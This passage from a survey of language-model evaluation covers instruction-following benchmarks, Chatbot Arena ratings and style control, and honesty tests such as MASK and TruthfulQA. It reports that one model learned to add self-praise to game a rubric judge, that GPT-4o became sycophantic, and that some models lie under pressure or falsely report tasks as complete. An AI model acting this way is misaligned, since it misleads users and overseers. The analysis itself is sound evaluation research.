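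### Fifty-eight unfamiliar constraints

By 2025, many leading models scored above 80 percent on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) argues that most models had overfitted to its 25 types of instruction, learning those types without learning to follow similar instructions. Developers had encouraged this by training models on IFEval's own list of instruction types. For example, NVIDIA's report on its Nemotron-4 model describes combining synthetic requests with constraints from IFEval.

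To test for overfitting, the team built IFBench, which has 58 new types of constraint. One requires the response to contain two statements for every question, another requires every third or fourth word to be in French, and another requires the response to use every standard punctuation mark, including the interrobang (?!). The team added these constraints to unreleased requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. People then checked that each constraint suited its request. The finished test has 300 prompts.

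GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 percent on IFBench. An 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model from Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), scored 81.1 percent on IFEval and 25.5 on IFBench. Overfitting can't explain the whole drop, because IFBench's constraints are difficult by design. One is to put every third word in French, which most people would also find harder than avoiding commas, a constraint in IFEval.

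Two training experiments give more direct evidence of overfitting. In one, the training and test prompts used the same types of constraint but different numbers. For instance, the maximum was 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. Models trained this way consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the same range as the test. In the other, the team trained models on 29 new types of constraint plus 5 to 25 of IFEval's own. Including all of IFEval's types gave the best IFEval score but made much less difference on IFBench.

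### Better scores and worse answers

The team then used the checking programs to compute the reward for reinforcement learning. Each training prompt combined an ordinary request with one or more constraints from IFEval's list or the 29 new types, but none from IFBench. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, a program checked which constraints each response satisfied, and training made the successful responses more likely.

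The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, which had already been through instruction tuning and DPO. The last row adds a reward model, discussed below.

| Version of Tulu 3 | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| Reward from programs | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 |
| Reward from programs and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 | | |

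The model gained 19 points on IFBench without training on any of its 58 types of instruction, which is good evidence that it learned something general. However, its AlpacaEval score fell by more than a third, while its mathematics and knowledge scores fell only slightly. AlpacaEval uses a model judge, so some of that drop could come from losing features that raise the judge's scores, without any loss of substance.

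Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate how well each answer served the request with the constraint removed. On both IFEval and IFBench prompts, it gave higher ratings to the answers the model produced before the training. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained model. If a user wants a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, a recipe that complies will look strange to a judge who doesn't know about the constraint.

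In one printed example, the prompt asks how much a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit, and requires at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, the word "interview" five times and several unrelated keywords. The overtrained model writes the required words in bold over and over. Almost any judge would reject this answer, but the programs reward it.

The same training on a Qwen2.5-7B base model produced an even wider gap between following instructions and being useful. The model had not previously been tuned as an assistant, yet it scored 53.7 percent on IFBench, ahead of GPT-4.1. It scored only 1.1 on AlpacaEval and solved only 15.3 percent of the GSM8K problems, though the format of its answers may have lowered the GSM8K figure. The team attributes the low scores to the lack of other post-training. A model can therefore do well on IFBench while lacking most of what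 makes an assistant useful.

To counter this, the team added a reward model trained on preferences. A response that earned a positive reward from the programs gained an extra point if the reward model rated it above a threshold, and lost half a point otherwise. This restored most of the AlpacaEval score but lost about three quarters of the gain on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues consider the combination a good balance and call for more work on it. It also brings preferences, and any biases they carry, back into the training.

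### Expert rubrics

Counting words cannot check most of what users want, so later tests have a language model answer specific questions about each response. For *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote 1,645 prompts, each with a rubric of up to 20 yes-or-no criteria. Some prompts contain six or more instructions, others depend on instructions from earlier in a conversation, and others test whether the model obeys the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives before the user writes anything. A response passes only if the judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, finds that it meets every criterion.

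Rubrics can cover tone and context without checking whether a response is true. In one rubric from the paper, the user wants five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, a mountain region in the United States. The criteria check whether the trail names are bold, italic and underlined, whether the hikes are in order of length, and whether two trails from an earlier answer have been removed, but not whether the stated walking times are right. The team wanted to isolate instruction following, so it avoided prompts that overlap with factuality.

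Using a judge also brings back the risk that a model will learn to write whatever the judge rewards. When He and colleagues used a rubric judge as the reward in training, the model began to add claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses. They dealt with this by training a better judge and adding two criteria, against self-praise and unfinished answers. The resulting version of Llama 4 Maverick improved from 51.4 to 58.1 percent on AdvancedIF. Its IFEval score, which was already too close to the maximum to show much improvement, rose only from 89.9 to 90.0 percent.

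Mehta and colleagues designed their benchmark, ComplexConstraints, to test whether responses address what users mean as well as what they literally ask. In one of their examples, a user asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarizing an economics article written in Spanish. A rubric based only on the literal request would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary. The benchmark has 75 prompts with 10 to 40 criteria each, some of them unstated in the prompt, and a response must meet all of them to pass. A model that met each of 20 criteria 95 percent of the time would pass only 36 percent of such prompts if its failures were independent.

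Mehta and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 900 prompts of this kind, using rewards from a model judge. The share of criteria it met on new prompts rose from 57.9 to 73.4 percent, almost matching a Qwen model about 60 times larger without this training. They relate this to the superficial alignment hypothesis because a small amount of expert data was enough. But the model had already been through post-training, and it learned from detailed feedback on many attempts, whereas LIMA was trained to imitate 1,000 finished answers.

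The trained model also improved by 8.4 points on AdvancedIF, which Mehta and colleagues describe as the work of different rubric authors. This check is less independent than that description suggests, because Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells expert-written data and supplied AdvancedIF's prompts. A gain of 10.1 points on MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations, is better evidence that the training generalized. All of these gains come from a single training run.

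### Several turns and conflicting instructions

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, returned to program checks but spread the instructions over a conversation. They took 54 of IFBench's 58 constraints and placed one to three in each conversation of 4 to 10 user turns. Only the final response counts, and it must satisfy every constraint. To make sure the tasks were possible, the team kept only those that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 could solve in at least one of eight attempts.

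The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4 percent of these tasks, and the average was 25.1 percent. Most models' pass rates with three constraints were only about a third of their rates with one, while longer conversations had no detectable effect. Models were no more likely to violate an early instruction than a recent one, so forgetting does not seem to be the main cause of failure.

A second set of ComplexIF tasks uses rubrics, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best on it. However, Opus 4.6 wrote these tasks and their criteria, the team kept only tasks that Opus 4.6 had solved, and it was one of the three judges. Its lead is therefore weak evidence that it follows such instructions better than the other models. Xu and colleagues found that changing the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but left the ranking of models nearly the same.

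In all these tests, the model should obey every instruction that applies. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this from instruction hierarchy, which determines which instruction should prevail when two conflict. A model that obeys every command it reads might do well on IFEval and still follow a malicious command hidden in a web page, against its developer's instructions.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) used program checks to study conflicts between the system prompt and the user. Of the eight models tested, some gave more weight to the system prompt, some gave more to the user, and others were unaffected by where an instruction appeared. The conflicts were about formatting, wording and style, because programs can check those, so the results don't show whether models settle conflicts about meaning or safety in the same way.

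### Scores of 2026 models

On 11 May 2026, Ai2 posted IFBench scores from tests run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. The company includes IFBench in its Intelligence Index, a combined score for general capability. The table compares these scores with ComplexConstraints scores from 3 June 2026.

| Model | Intelligence Index | IFBench | ComplexConstraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | | 82.9% | 16.9% |
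| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 77.1% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 75.9% | 38.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57 | 73.9% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57 | 54.3–58.6% | 33.6% |

xAI's Grok 4.20 leads on IFBench but passes fewer than half as many ComplexConstraints prompts as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 is far behind GPT-5.4 on IFBench but far ahead of it on ComplexConstraints. Some of these differences may come from different versions or reasoning settings. ComplexConstraints also has only 75 prompts, so the order of its top models could be due to chance. Still, the large reversals are a reason not to treat either score as a general measure of instruction following.

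Mercor's undated page *AdvancedIF* lists a top score of 86.7 percent on that benchmark. Artificial Analysis' undated leaderboard *IFBench Benchmark* lists a top score of 83.3 percent, for a version of Grok 4.3. Leading models now do about as well on IFBench as many did on IFEval in 2025. IFBench's 58 constraints have been public since July 2025, so developers may have trained on similar ones. Finding out how much of the improvement is general would require another set of new constraints.

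Ai2's post quotes an Artificial Analysis employee who says that IFBench scores cluster by model family and that most developers invest more in training for coding and tool use. A family's high score may therefore reflect a decision to train models to follow precise instructions more than any broad difference in helpfulness.

### Obedience as a necessary condition

A high score on IFBench is good evidence that a model can find several explicit constraints in a request and satisfy them together, but poor evidence that it serves the user's purpose, as the flower shop example shows. The score also provides almost no evidence about honesty. One IFEval prompt asks for a blog post about the latest US news, with a title, fewer than five sentences and at least 250 words. A model without access to the news could pass by inventing some, and would fail if it briefly admitted that it did not know.

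The same problem applies to refusals. If a user asks for a defamatory article of at most 300 words, a short refusal and an article within the limit both pass. If the user asks for at least 400 words, the short refusal fails and a long enough article passes. In both cases the program checks the length, not whether the model should have declined. These tests also don't show whether a model working as an agent stays within the limits it has been given.

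Defenders of these tests can fairly reply that a helpful answer must obey explicit limits. Ai2 argues that users often ask for several things at once and that missing even one can ruin the answer. An application form may reject a statement that is ten words too long, however well written. A program catches such failures every time, while model judges often overlook them or give more weight to other qualities.

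This is a good argument for taking low scores seriously, at least when the constraints resemble what users need. Pyatkin and colleagues concede that some of their constraints may seem unnatural or contrived, and a user may never care that a model can't put every third word in French. But even when a constraint matters, an answer can satisfy it without being helpful. A stricter test could count a response only if it also answered the request correctly, but for most open-ended requests, a person or a model would have to judge whether it did.

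## Evidence from public leaderboards and deployed chatbots

Nearly every test described so far uses a fixed list of prompts. On a public leaderboard or in a released product, people ask whatever they like and react to the answers, so developers can see what users prefer. The largest public record of such preferences comes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena).

### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and sees answers from two models, labelled A and B. After one or more exchanges, the visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that hiding the names stops people from judging a model by its reputation. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes between April 2023 and January 2024. By June 2026, Arena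 claimed more than 82 million.

A simple win rate would depend on which opponents a model happened to face. The operators therefore use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model m a strength ξ(m) and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(ξ(B) − ξ(A))).

Reward models turn a gap between two rewards into a probability in the same way. The operators choose the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, giving extra weight to model pairs the site showed less often. They then convert the strengths to the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

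If model A is rated 1,250 and model B is rated 1,200, the 50-point gap equals 0.288 on the original scale (50 × ln 10 / 400), so A should win 1/(1 + e^(−0.288)), or 57 percent, of their battles. If model C is rated 1,150, A should beat C 64 percent of the time, even if the two have never met. This prediction assumes that preferences are consistent across opponents and that the recorded battles are a fair sample.

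A model's rank is one more than the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Several models can therefore share a rank, and a small change in rating can move a model several places.

### What voters miss

Voters are self-selected and choose their own prompts. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers, whose questions may not resemble professional use. They also acknowledge that their study overlooks safety.

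Graduate students checked the quality of the votes by judging samples of 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and a weaker model. They did not know which model had written which answer. They looked up facts and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Voter and expert agree | Two experts agree | GPT-4 Turbo's win rate: voters | GPT-4 Turbo's win rate: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
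| Llama-2-13B | 72.8–77.8% | 89.8% | 81.2% | 86.9–89.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8–83.1% | 79.4% | 76.3% | 82.5–89.4% |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. Voters agreed with experts less often than experts agreed with each other, which Chiang and colleagues attribute mostly to voters making mistakes and overlooking factual errors.

The agreement rates are less reassuring than they look, because voters and experts both preferred GPT-4 Turbo most of the time. If there were no ties, a voter and an expert choosing independently at the rates in the table would agree on 73 to 75 percent of the battles with Llama, and the observed agreement is hardly higher. In the battles with GPT-3.5 Turbo, independent choices would agree 67 to 71 percent of the time, and the observed agreement is somewhat higher than that.

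The votes still ranked the stronger model first, but they understated its lead. Its 81.2 percent win rate over Llama in the votes corresponds to a lead of about 254 rating points, while its win rates among the experts correspond to 329 and 370. Factual errors may therefore lower a model's Arena rating less than they should.

Surge AI's assessment is much harsher. It reviewed 500 Arena votes, disagreed with 52 percent, and says that voters choose answers that look impressive over correct ones. But Surge AI sells expert-written data, so it has a commercial reason to fault volunteers' votes.

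### Controlling for length and layout

In 2024 GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high on Arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined some of its battles, particularly those with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that GPT-4o mini had a distinctive style with many lists and line breaks, and that Claude refused slightly too many requests.

That August, the research group then running the site introduced style control, described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). The method adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

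P(A beats B) = σ(β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄),

where β is a model's strength after the correction and σ turns a gap into a probability, as before. Each z compares the two answers on one feature: length in tokens, or the number of lists, headers or bold passages. The team divides the difference between the answers by their sum before normalizing it. An extra 20 tokens therefore matter much more when the other answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500. Each γ says how strongly a feature predicts votes. The correction for length in AlpacaEval follows the same idea, but here the votes come from people.

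| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |
| Layout only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

If one unit of z is a standard deviation, as is usual after normalizing, an answer one standard deviation longer would beat an equally strong model's answer 56 percent of the time. That is an advantage of about 43 rating points, compared with about 5 for the same increase in lists. LMSYS concludes that length matters most and layout second. The layout coefficients are larger when length is left out, probably because long answers tend to have more lists and headers, so the coefficients include some of the effect of length.

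The next table shows how the corrections changed some models' overall ranks.

| Model | No correction | Length only | Layout only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell well behind, and both Claude models rose. LMSYS says Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but its overall rank did not change with the full correction. On hard prompts, it rose only from fourth to third. ChatGPT-4o stayed first throughout, so these four features do not explain its lead.

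Layout affected some models' rankings more than its small coefficients suggest. Correcting for layout alone moved Claude 3 Opus up eight places, compared with two for length alone. A model that formats nearly every answer gains a little in nearly every battle, and when ratings are close, a small gain can move it several places.

### Useful layout or impressive layout

Style control estimates how models would rank if their answers had the same length and layout. Whether this improves the ranking depends on why voters liked a particular length or layout. If numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, correcting for them ignores a real difference in quality. The correction helps if voters merely take the steps as a sign of care, because the uncorrected ranking would reward appearance.

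Suppose a developer changes a model to write every answer in numbered steps, and the model then wins 56 of 100 battles instead of 50. The six extra wins may have come from users who found the steps useful, or from users who were impressed by how they looked. The votes and the coefficient would be the same in both cases.

The coefficients can also reflect qualities other than style. LMSYS gives the example of a model writing out its steps on a reasoning question, which makes the answer longer and may also make it more likely to be correct. The regression would then attribute to length votes that people cast for correctness, and the corrected ratings of models that write long answers would be too low. The opposite problem occurs when the regression omits a style feature, because that feature's effect stays in the rating. The operators later added emoji counts and how positive or negative an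 answer sounds to the regression. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, caution that a positive tone might also accompany better answers.

LMSYS planned randomized trials to separate the effect of layout from that of content. If a program reformatted answers at random before voters saw them, differences in content could no longer explain the effect of layout. Such a trial would show which layout voters prefer, but not whether it helps them. To test that, researchers would have to measure how well readers use each version, such as how quickly they find a step or how often they notice an error.

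Until someone does, neither ranking is clearly right, and it is safer to read them together. A model that ranks high in both does not depend on these features. If a model drops sharply, its answers may only look good, or it may be good at explaining things. Tests with known answers can help tell which.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick. The announcement, quoted by Willison (2025), attributes the rating to "an experimental chat version". The version that developers could download was different.

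In a statement also quoted by Willison, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and promised to update its policies. The Decoder (2025) reports that the model's answers in these battles were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

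LMArena then added the downloadable version of Maverick. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* cites a user's post that placed it 32nd. Meta said it experimented with different versions and that the customized one was optimized for chat. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customized models.

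If both versions came from the same base model, as their shared name suggests, post-training caused most of the difference in rank. The published battles suggest that style was a large part of the reason. However, the customization may have changed more than style, and outsiders could not download the experimental version to score it on tests with known answers. A developer who chose Maverick for its rating of 1417 would have received a model that voters liked much less.

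### The best of many tries

Meta had also tested many other versions on the site, which let developers test several models anonymously and published scores only for those they released. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 2 million battles and identified 27 private Meta models in the run-up to the Llama 4 release.

Selecting the best score inflates a rating even when the models are equally good, because every score includes some luck. To show this, the team submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of roughly 20 points. Four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins overlap, so the scores are no evidence of a real difference, but a developer who could publish only the higher score would still benefit.

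The two sides disagree about how large the gain is. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants in one part of their paper, and about 100 points from testing 10 in another. Arena replies that such figures depend on how much variation the simulation assumes. It estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes come in. As a rough check, if 27 identical models each had a 95 percent margin of error of 21 points, the highest-scoring one would on average score about 21 points too high. That would raise its expected win rate against an equal model from 50 to 53 percent.

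Selecting among models that differ has a more lasting effect. The team also submitted two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B that had both done well in internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. If the gap is real, new votes will not remove it. Arena sees this kind of selection as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues see a risk that developers will fit their models to Arena instead of improving them generally. Both can be right, because private testing selects for whatever difference between the variants wins votes, which could be greater accuracy or more emojis.

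Developers can also use Arena's data for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a training mix from 0 to 70 percent, the tuned model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objects that Arena-Hard uses a model judge, so the result may not hold for human votes. It is still good evidence that training on prompts similar to a test's can raise a preference score without a comparable improvement elsewhere.

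The paper estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data. Arena says open models account for 40.9 percent of battles, not the 8.8 percent the paper reports. But the lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding models with downloadable weights brings the paper's estimate to 38.6 percent, close to Arena's.

Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which submits its own models to the site. Arena says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models before release. Arena did not agree to the paper's demand that it publish every private score. Since September 2025, it has marked the score of a model tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model has received enough votes after its release.

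### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users can also rate its answers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, trained with a new reward based partly on these ratings. Three days later, the company began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, calls the responses "overly supportive but disingenuous".

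OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which use prepared datasets to test areas such as math, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users and examined their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and their usage. These users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response and later called this decision "the wrong call".

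OpenAI's early assessment is that the new reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Neither of the company's statements includes figures from the user trial or an estimate of how much each change contributed. The case therefore shows that a model can pass preference tests with real users and still be badly sycophantic, but it is weaker evidence that thumbs ratings were the cause.

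Correcting for length and layout would probably not have revealed the problem. Flattery is partly a matter of tone, but a chatbot that tells angry users their anger is justified is also making a claim, which may be false or harmful. Ratings of single answers may also miss harm that builds up over many conversations, and OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

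Within two days of the full release, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring convinced it that something was wrong. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when user trials look good.

### Arena in late 2026

Arena still ranks text models by votes, but its operators have changed which votes they count and what they correct for. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that they stopped applying style control by default to the search ranking in August 2025, because style affected votes differently in search. A single correction for style may therefore not suit every kind of request. Since November 2025, a separate ranking has used only the 5.5 percent of prompts that Arena classes as expert-level.

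In May 2026 the operators began to count votes from a new source, the 10 percent of ordinary one-model chats that the site had been turning into battles. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the developer whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. The operators added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry model. The correction for position is easier to defend than style control, since an answer's position does not affect its usefulness.

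When Arena introduced a factuality ranking in July 2026, it said that votes may not always reflect whether an answer is correct, because checking claims by hand is slow. The new ranking combines votes with a measure of factuality, and Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defines a factual claim as one that credible online sources support. Users have to select this ranking themselves, and the default is still based on preference. Because the new ranking is a weighted combination, a popular style can still make up for some false claims.

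AutoEvals, also added in July, ranks models using reward models based on millions of Arena preferences, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026). It can score models without waiting for new votes, but a reward model that predicts votes accurately will also reproduce the voters' mistakes.

Since June 2026, Arena has ranked agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) using signals from real sessions, such as whether users download the files or ask for another attempt. These signals also need checking, because one score measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A model could therefore earn credit only if it made mistakes, and making more gave it more chances. Arena changed the formula in September. In October it added an Alignment Index, which counts unauthorized actions, false attribution and cases where an agent deceptively presents a task as complete.

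## Tests of honesty

An agent that reports an unfinished task as complete may be misleading its user, or it may have wrongly concluded that it had finished. The transcript can be the same in both cases, and most benchmarks collect no evidence of what the model internally represented as true when it wrote the report.

### Four qualities and one capital city

If a user asks for the capital of Australia and a model answers Sydney because it has learned the wrong answer, the model is inaccurate but honest, because it asserts what it represents as true. If a model answers Canberra to a neutral question but writes Sydney in a brochure to please a client, it is dishonest, even though it has learned the correct answer.

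Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, so measuring it takes many answers. A model that assigns 80 percent confidence to each of 100 answers about capital cities and gets 60 right is overconfident. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear, as when a model changes its answer for Australia's capital from Canberra to Sydney because the user says, "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney."

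When a model changes its answer about Australia's capital after a user's remark, the change is dishonest if the model still represents Canberra as the capital. If the remark made the model unsure, the fault is closer to poor calibration. A model can also flatter a user without saying anything false.

### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. (This Lin is not the one who tested the URIAL prompt.) One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest version of GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest gave a true but useless answer about what mirrors are.

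The best model Lin and colleagues tested gave true answers to 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for a human participant. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. The team suggests that larger models reproduce their training text better, including its misconceptions. Some of the gap between models and people arises because the team chose 437 of the questions after discarding any that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly.

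The test compares an answer with the facts, not with what the model represents as true. A model that repeats the superstition about mirrors therefore loses the same mark whether it represents the superstition as true or false. "No comment" also counts as a true answer, even if the model could have given the right one, so a model that always gave that answer would score 100 percent. The team therefore also rated informativeness. Only 21 percent of the best model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87 percent of the participant's.

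Even larger models later reversed the trend, doing better on TruthfulQA as they grew, which is what we would expect if the score mostly tracks knowledge. Feuer and colleagues' use of world knowledge as a proxy for honesty has the same weakness. The TruthfulQA gains from LIMA's examples or from a new output layer are evidence of better accuracy or more caution, but not necessarily of more honesty.

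### Comparing a statement with a belief

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and is meant to make someone accept it as true. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to say otherwise. This definition doesn't depend on whether models have beliefs in a human sense.

Each of MASK's 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent (it was 11.4 percent). The team asks the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, the team adds two related questions to check that the model's answers are consistent. In a separate prompt, the team puts the model in a situation that rewards a false answer, such as writing a press statement for an organization with something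 to hide. A model judge then identifies the answer in each response, and a program compares the answers.

The table shows the possible outcomes for the poverty question.

| Neutral answers | Statement under pressure | Accuracy | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | accurate | honest |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | accurate | lie |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | inaccurate | honest |
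| Not above 5% | Above 5% | inaccurate | lie |
| Above 5% | Avoids the question | accurate | evasive |
| Inconsistent | Any | no belief | not counted as a lie |

A test that scored only what the model says under pressure would give the second and third rows the same score. In the fourth row, the model's statement is true but still counts as a lie because it contradicts the model's answers to neutral prompts.

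Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and listed lie rates for ten. Of those ten, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6 percent of the examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63 percent. GPT-4o lied in 44.5 percent.

Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The models came from several developers who had tuned them differently, so the negative correlation does not show that extra compute makes a model lie. The researchers attribute the higher honesty scores to design decisions and fine-tuning rather than to capabilities from pretraining alone. If they are right, pretraining could supply nearly all of a model's knowledge, as LIMA claims, while post-training largely determines whether the model reports that knowledge truthfully.

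The honesty score is 100 minus the percentage of examples in which the model lied, so evasion and inconsistent beliefs both raise it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4, but no model was openly honest in more than 46 percent of examples. At least 27 of Claude's points therefore came from examples in which it took no clear position or had no consistent belief. Excluding those examples, it was honest at most 63 percent of the time.

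Critics could also object that some prompts ask for the falsehood outright. A model that complies would score well on an instruction-following test, but MASK counts the result as a lie because readers might believe the text. According to Scale Labs' *MASK*, such direct requests make up 15 to 25 percent of most categories and about half of the disinformation prompts. These requests could therefore account for much of the lying by the models that lied least, though not for most of Grok 2's. The model judge is another source of error. The automated result matched human labels in 86.4 percent of 150 checked examples.

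### Later MASK scores

Scores have since risen a great deal. The top score on Scale Labs' undated leaderboard, which is based on 500 private examples, is 96.3 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95.3 percent in its reasoning mode, while Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental scores 55.9 percent and Llama 4 Maverick 49.7 percent. These three models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

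Part of the rise may come from how contributors wrote the prompts. They looked for situations that made certain 2024 models lie, and later models may have different weaknesses. Longer reasoning alone does not explain the rise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82.1 percent with reasoning and 72.3 percent without it, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about 49 percent either way.

MASK also leaves out some kinds of dishonesty. It counts only false statements, so a model that misleads by withholding a fact loses nothing.

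### When a guess costs nothing

A test can discourage honesty without pressuring the model to lie. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) start from the usual scoring rule, which gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On 100 questions where a model is 30 percent sure of each answer, always guessing would on average earn 30 points and produce 70 false statements, while always admitting ignorance would earn zero.

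They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive only if p is greater than t, so answering pays exactly when the model is confident enough.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score if 30% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
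|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | −1.00 |

With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, a model that is 30 percent sure of its answer scores better on average by admitting ignorance. A small penalty is not enough, since at a threshold of 0.25 guessing still scores slightly better. (The paper gives the penalty at a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

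Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including IFEval and MMLU-Pro, give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance may score lower than giving a fair answer with invented facts.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" explains why a base model makes factual errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer them from other facts. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least 20 percent of birthday questions wrong. Fine-tuning on a thousand curated examples, as LIMA did, could hardly supply the missing facts, but it might teach the model to admit when it doesn't know them.

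The argument shows what would maximize a score, but not how much of today's hallucination comes from training for benchmarks. An uncertain model can also guess honestly by saying "My best guess is 14 March", but most tests score that answer the same as a flat assertion of the date.

### Teaching a model facts it does not know

An expert who writes training answers often includes facts that the model never learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how such facts affect a PaLM 2 base model. They asked the model each question many times, with ten different sets of sample questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

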